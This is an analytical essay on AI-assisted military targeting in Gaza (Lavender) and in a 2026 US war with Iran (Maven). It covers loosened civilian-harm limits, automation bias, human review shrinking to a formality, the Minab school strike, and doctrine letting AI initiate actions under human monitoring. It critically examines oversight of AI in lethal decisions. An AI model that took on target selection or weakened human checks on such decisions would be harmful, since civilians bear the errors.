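The best-documented decision was about how much risk to civilians the military would allow. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to a summary in Dawn, the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day.

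The daily limit may have mattered more once software was supplying targets. Under the order's limit of 20 civilians per strike, ten strikes could put up to 200 people at risk, and 100 strikes up to 2,000, without any strike violating the order.

| Decision | Reported account | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on Lavender's names | The army approved this after one sample check (+972 Magazine) | No tool can be the sole basis for a target |
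| Permitted civilian harm | Senior command set a general limit of 20 per strike (Kingsley) | Commanders weigh each strike individually, never by category |
| Checks on a name | One human source instead of two, and sometimes none (The Washington Post) | An analyst examines the evidence and an authorised officer approves |
| Final approval | Mid-ranking officers, within the limit (Kingsley) | An operational commander |

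The Lavender investigation does not identify who approved reliance on the lists, so outsiders cannot tell who should be held responsible for that decision. The IDF makes the operational commander responsible for the strike, but the Post's sources said that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not specify whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who did not know this had no particular reason to ask for a second source.

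Commanders could also receive very simplified information about civilians. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated the share of residents remaining in an area by dividing the number of mobile phones there by the usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 1,000 residents, a count of 250 phones would produce a green light. The count would miss anyone without a working phone, including children. If only half the people still there had one, 500 people would be present, twice as many as the display implied.

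The officers said that people changed the rules under pressure, sometimes far down the hierarchy. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that the army lowered the score threshold for attacks on days when too few people met it. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision for someone at his level to make. B. also said that the number of civilian deaths permitted per junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again.

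Changing the threshold was a flexible way to command, but a shortage of targets prompted it, and a shortage is not evidence that the next person on the list is a militant. The IDF's published procedures leave no room for such changes. They would be more convincing with records of who could change the threshold and when anyone did.

### Did the machine change how officers thought?

In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton argues that a team of people and software thinks differently from people alone. Software works best with what it can count, so the team drifts towards aims it can measure, such as the number of enemies killed. An opponent's will to fight is harder to measure and gets less attention.

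According to Layton, foot soldiers in Gaza were easier to locate than senior commanders, so they soon dominated the target lists even though they mattered less. The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Officers came to trust Lavender and showed automation bias, along with "action bias", a preference for acting over waiting. They also left the thinking to the machine, which is known as cognitive offloading. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, applies the same term to human oversight more generally. Layton suggests that this helped push the IDF into a war of attrition that was still slowly wearing Hamas down after 14 months.

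Some of the testimony fits Layton's argument. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". He also said that officers dropped their early checks after the system had usually been right. But Layton takes the 20-second figure from the same reporting, so his argument does not corroborate that reporting. The emphasis on junior fighters also has simpler explanations. After 7 October the army had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, and most senior leaders had gone into tunnels.

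In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, said that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with humans for having the wrong rules. He also warned against hasty conclusions because the IDF had not given outsiders access to its system. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the technology problematic but told +972 Magazine that humans make the decisions about its use.

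The timing supports them. The order on civilian harm reportedly came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Action bias may also have come from ordinary workplace pressure, since a source in the IDF's targets division said its staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

An example based on one officer's description of a typical house shows how much the limit on civilian harm matters. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If ten of the men are wrongly marked, 1,010 civilians die, including those ten men. A perfect list would spare those ten homes, but 900 civilians would still die in the other 90. A limit of five civilians per strike would prevent all 100 attacks, however accurate the list. B. said that the temporary limit of five made it very difficult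 to attack, because whole families were at home.

The software still increased the scale of targeting, because an army that built 50 target files a year by hand could not have pursued tens of thousands of junior militants, whatever its commanders permitted. Leaders also shaped how people used the tools. According to the Post, Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit behind them, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. Former commanders said the emphasis on technology had made it harder for junior analysts to warn their superiors.

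The IDF could test Layton's narrower claim, that working with Lavender changed the officers' own judgement. If it kept records of which names analysts rejected, specialists who did not know the analysts' decisions could re-examine samples from different weeks of the war. If the analysts missed more errors as the weeks passed, while the rules and the time for each name stayed the same, that would be good evidence for Layton's claim.

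## Maven and US targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran; the American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. American forces sorted intelligence and developed targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that NATO also uses. As in Gaza, the military says people made every final decision, and outsiders can see little of how. More is known about the American case in one respect, because researchers have studied an Army headquarters that spent years learning to work with the software.

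### What Maven brings together

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir later turned it into a system that combines data from many sources and recommends actions. Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024, and commanders can now ask for a list of targets of a particular kind, such as radar stations.

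GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives two figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, and language models raised the number of targets it could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. "Process" could mean anything from noticing a vehicle to completing a file on it, so the second figure doesn't show how many targets were ready to strike.

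Maven mainly speeds up the first steps of the targeting cycle, finding and fixing a target. ABC17 News describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, shows the software identifying possible targets and moving them into a workflow for leaders to consider. This previously took eight or nine separate systems.

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, software of this kind can then suggest to an artillery planner which threats matter most and which unit could best hit them. A person has to approve. Maven then sends the target data and the order to fire directly to the artillery's control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Maven also helps staffs assess the damage afterwards.

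Human approval therefore comes late, after software has helped to determine which objects became candidates. How much this matters depends partly on how accurately the software identifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe the system used in the 2026 war, but they are a reason for a staff to want an analyst to check the image as well as the software's label.

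### How the XVIII Airborne Corps changed its practice

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said the test showed "the art of the possible", although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting, and 20 people could do work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

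The corps achieved this by having operators and software engineers work together and revise the software continuously, so an officer who found a fault could explain it to someone able to fix it. According to Ding, Patriot's operators had little access to such people. The corps also fits Heifetz's idea of adaptive work better than most schemes labelled "adaptive", because its officers ran an experiment, accepted a poor result and changed how they did their own jobs.

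As with Aegis, frequent updates mean that officers have to keep relearning the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept this and call for continuous testing and for retraining both the algorithms and the people. They also note that users of such systems can redesign their workflows so that steps happen in parallel instead of one after another, a feature that deserves more attention from commanders. If a headquarters used this to run its legal review alongside its weapon selection, it might save an hour with no downside. But if it let approval go ahead before the review finished, it would be changing the division of judgement through a software setting. A headquarters needs to specify who may make that kind of change.

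The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 shows an impressive difference in staffing but doesn't measure mistakes. It also spans 19 years in which communications and sensors improved too. Some of the 2,000 presumably copied data between systems, which was work worth eliminating, but others checked their colleagues' work.

If a staff of 20 checked Manson's 1,000 targets a day, working 12-hour days and doing nothing else, each target would get a little over 14 minutes. At 5,000 targets a day, each would get less than three. A headquarters in a real campaign would have more people, but the example shows how quickly a smaller staff can run out of time for review.

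Maven spread quickly after the corps' success. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The memo's other aims were to speed up AI-enabled decisions and connect sensors more closely to weapons.

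A command can have a Maven licence without having the corps' habits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon's AI office collect the corps' lessons and send teams to the combatant commands to help with data and evaluation. They also want staffs to use new tools during real operations, so that engineers learn from experience. Using new tools this way is reasonable for their example of ammunition deliveries, where a bad plan usually delays a delivery. For target selection, a command should first run the new tool alongside its existing process, without acting on the tool's results.

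### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley said US forces used more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

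The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long an officer had to judge each target, because many people work in parallel and most of the planning happens earlier. The standard US air strike planning process takes 72 hours, and staffs normally close the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Most of the first day's targets were therefore probably on file before the war began, and reviewers may have had weeks to assess them.

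The next three days are a better test of how fast a staff could develop and approve targets during the fighting. If the first day accounted for 1,000 of the 2,000 targets, American forces hit about 330 a day after that. Over the full 96 hours they averaged 500 a day, not far above Israel's average of about 430 in the first 35 days in Gaza. But RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and attributes the increase to the country's widespread use of AI.

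It is hard to say how much of that increase AI produced. Central Command says AI tools helped it manage enormous amounts of data. Stanley declared that AI played a role in the 2,000 strikes, but that role could have ranged from only sorting photographs to doing nearly everything in the process leading to a strike. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, introducing an interview with Manson, complained that the government would not disclose which systems it uses or how well they work.

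In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no publicly reported system that used AI to manage the whole process of planning air strikes, though they acknowledge that they could not see classified work. They describe staffs still keeping target lists in spreadsheets and slides. They also thought AI was unlikely to choose weapons reliably, and that this task still required experienced people. Bryan Clark, however, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners now ask AI to choose weapons for the targets and build the chain of steps needed to strike them. Both accounts could be right, since planners may ask AI to do something it does unreliably.

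Former commanders mostly welcomed the help from AI. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff used to leave a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. David Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said the critical distinction was between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls that process.

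If humans always make the final decisions, as Cooper said they would, the United States stays on the acceptable side of Deptula's line between AI that supports decisions and AI that makes them. But in Talbert's example of the commander and the highlighted building, the AI also only supported the decision. RUSI similarly warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions even under strict rules.

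### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to Common Dreams. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, estimates that 120 children were killed. Common Dreams also cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible.

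A day after that report, House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the result. They wanted an answer by 20 March. The Pentagon told NBC News that the incident was under investigation and that it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

The preliminary conclusion covers who carried out the strike, not how the school became a target. The mistake could have occurred at several points. An old record might have listed the building as part of a nearby compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Software might have put the building on a target list because of that record, or because it misread an image. Reviewers might have checked the recommendation against the same old data, or rushed the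 check.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information operations officer who works with AI, considers old intelligence the most likely cause. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he argues that AI was probably not to blame and that people validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. His explanation is plausible, but he gives it as an opinion and cites no investigation.

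If Fecteau is right, the human review still failed, because several people looked at a school and approved it as a target. Adding reviewers would not have helped if they all saw the same outdated information. Old data and AI could both have contributed to the error. Maven is built to combine records quickly, so it can put an outdated entry on a target list faster than a clerk could, and that entry may look as current as the others around it.

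People make the same kind of error without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how separate headquarters edit their own copies of a target list, so one may still plan to bomb a site that another has moved to the no-strike list. A single shared system would prevent that, as long as someone updates the record when a building's use changes.

The preliminary finding supports attributing the strike to US forces. Determining whether AI was to blame would require evidence of when someone last updated the record on the building, whether Maven or a person first proposed the target, and what the approving officer saw. A command that logged these details for every strike could answer Jacobs's questions quickly.

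### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, while the Minab investigation was in the news, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the services choose and strike targets together. It did not publish the new version, so the public can read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents, reported the change on 25 June.

Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises that report. Under existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new text describes future systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision drew on several years of work and lessons from operations. A defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military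 leaders control each engagement.

The key phrase Wondrasek quotes, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", is too broad to support the conclusion that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. If Maven detects a truck that may be carrying a missile, it could send a drone for a closer look, open a target file, check which units are in range, or order one of them to fire unless somebody objects. All four actions could fit the phrase, but the first three mostly save time and only the order to fire removes the need for approval.

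Based on the published evidence, the doctrine may allow only the first three. A system that fired unless somebody objected would also count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. But readers cannot tell where the doctrine sets the limit, and the officers who have to apply it most need to know.

The official statements are consistent with either reading. The defence official described what the tools do now, while the doctrine describes systems that may come later, so both can be accurate. Cooper's "always" is harder to reconcile with the doctrine if AI may one day start an engagement. The Joint Staff could remove the doubt by publishing a list of the steps that AI may start, without sensitive details.

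According to Wondrasek, the text includes guidance on reducing civilian harm and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also acknowledges that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. Wondrasek writes for a software company's blog and relies on Bloomberg's reporting, so this account is second-hand. If it is accurate, the text warns staff against relying too much on AI without explaining how to recognise when they are doing so.

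The way the change came about is itself a problem. A week before Bloomberg's report, an expert named Tsotniashvili warned in Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch could reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. Doctrine is even easier to change. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some targeting methods from an enemy, but disclosing the general rule on who starts an action and who approves it would reveal very little to Iran about where the next strike will fall.

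### Whether staffs use the saved time to check

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they were concerned AI was taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, leaving people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

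The hearing appears to have been the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The notice lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, but no Pentagon official to explain how the department reviews targets.

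Just Security shares Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's worry about lost judgement and warns that human review could become a "procedural formality". Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that an army's standard of civilian protection can gradually fall as the army accepts limited human judgement and treats probabilities as legal assessments. It wants states to set out in their doctrine how they will maintain that standard when using AI.

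Maven could also help protect civilians. Analysts who no longer copy figures between spreadsheets have more time to examine a target, and staffs that can search all their records may find the one report that a building is now a clinic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a commander can use the time saved to act faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. They cite research on how AI could help prevent civilian harm, but also list risks that could increase it. For example, officers may stop cross-checking because they believe the software has done it, and leaders may cut staff and time because preparation has become so quick. They conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well AI is implemented and how well humans oversee it.

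An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A staff has 600 working hours a day, and each target takes 50 minutes to prepare and ten to review. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes. One target in 20 is wrong, a ten-minute review catches 80 per cent of the errors, and a 55-minute review catches 90 per cent.

| How the staff works | Targets a day | Review time for each | Wrong targets approved a day |
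|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 600 | 10 minutes | 6 |
| Uses the saved time to review | 600 | 55 minutes | 3 |
| Uses the saved time for more targets | 2,400 | 10 minutes | 24 |

The same software can halve the daily number of wrong targets or quadruple it, depending on the commander's choice. The faster staff makes no more mistakes in total if the target list is fixed. If the enemy has only 2,400 targets worth striking, for example, the faster staff makes 24 mistakes in one day, and the old staff would have made the same 24 over four days. But in Gaza, the officers said, the list grew when the staff needed more targets.

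A slower campaign also gives staff time to learn from a mistake. If outdated records caused a wrong strike on the first day, staff could check every other target drawn from those records before the second day. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours will have hit most of them before anyone understands what went wrong.

The Pentagon's recent choices do not suggest that it is using the saved time to protect civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth repeatedly dismissed lawmakers' concerns about civilian harm and the laws of war when he testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 29 April. It also describes a coordinated Pentagon campaign to erode work on preventing such harm. The Intercept is a critical outlet, and Hegseth would surely reject that description. But the people who work on preventing civilian harm are the most likely to know that a building is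 a school, and software cannot replace their knowledge unless someone enters it.

Fecteau defends the way the military uses AI but shares part of the critics' worry. He thinks the greater danger is that recommendations that seem certain will encourage people to agree with them instead of scrutinising them, and he wants doctrine to put human judgement first. Talbert has suggested some ways to do this, which Wondrasek summarises. Talbert proposes that the analyst who finds a target should not be the commander who authorises the strike, that the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and that the analyst should explain that judgement in one sentence.

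Hiding the score is the most promising of these. A mere description of the adviser swayed the West Point cadets, and a confidence score could do the same to analysts. An analyst who commits to a view before seeing the score can at least compare it with the machine's. The written sentence would also give investigators a record to examine after a strike like the one on Minab. If recording a judgement took two minutes, covering all 1,000 targets of the war's first day would have taken about 33 hours of staff time, or 20 minutes each for 100 analysts.
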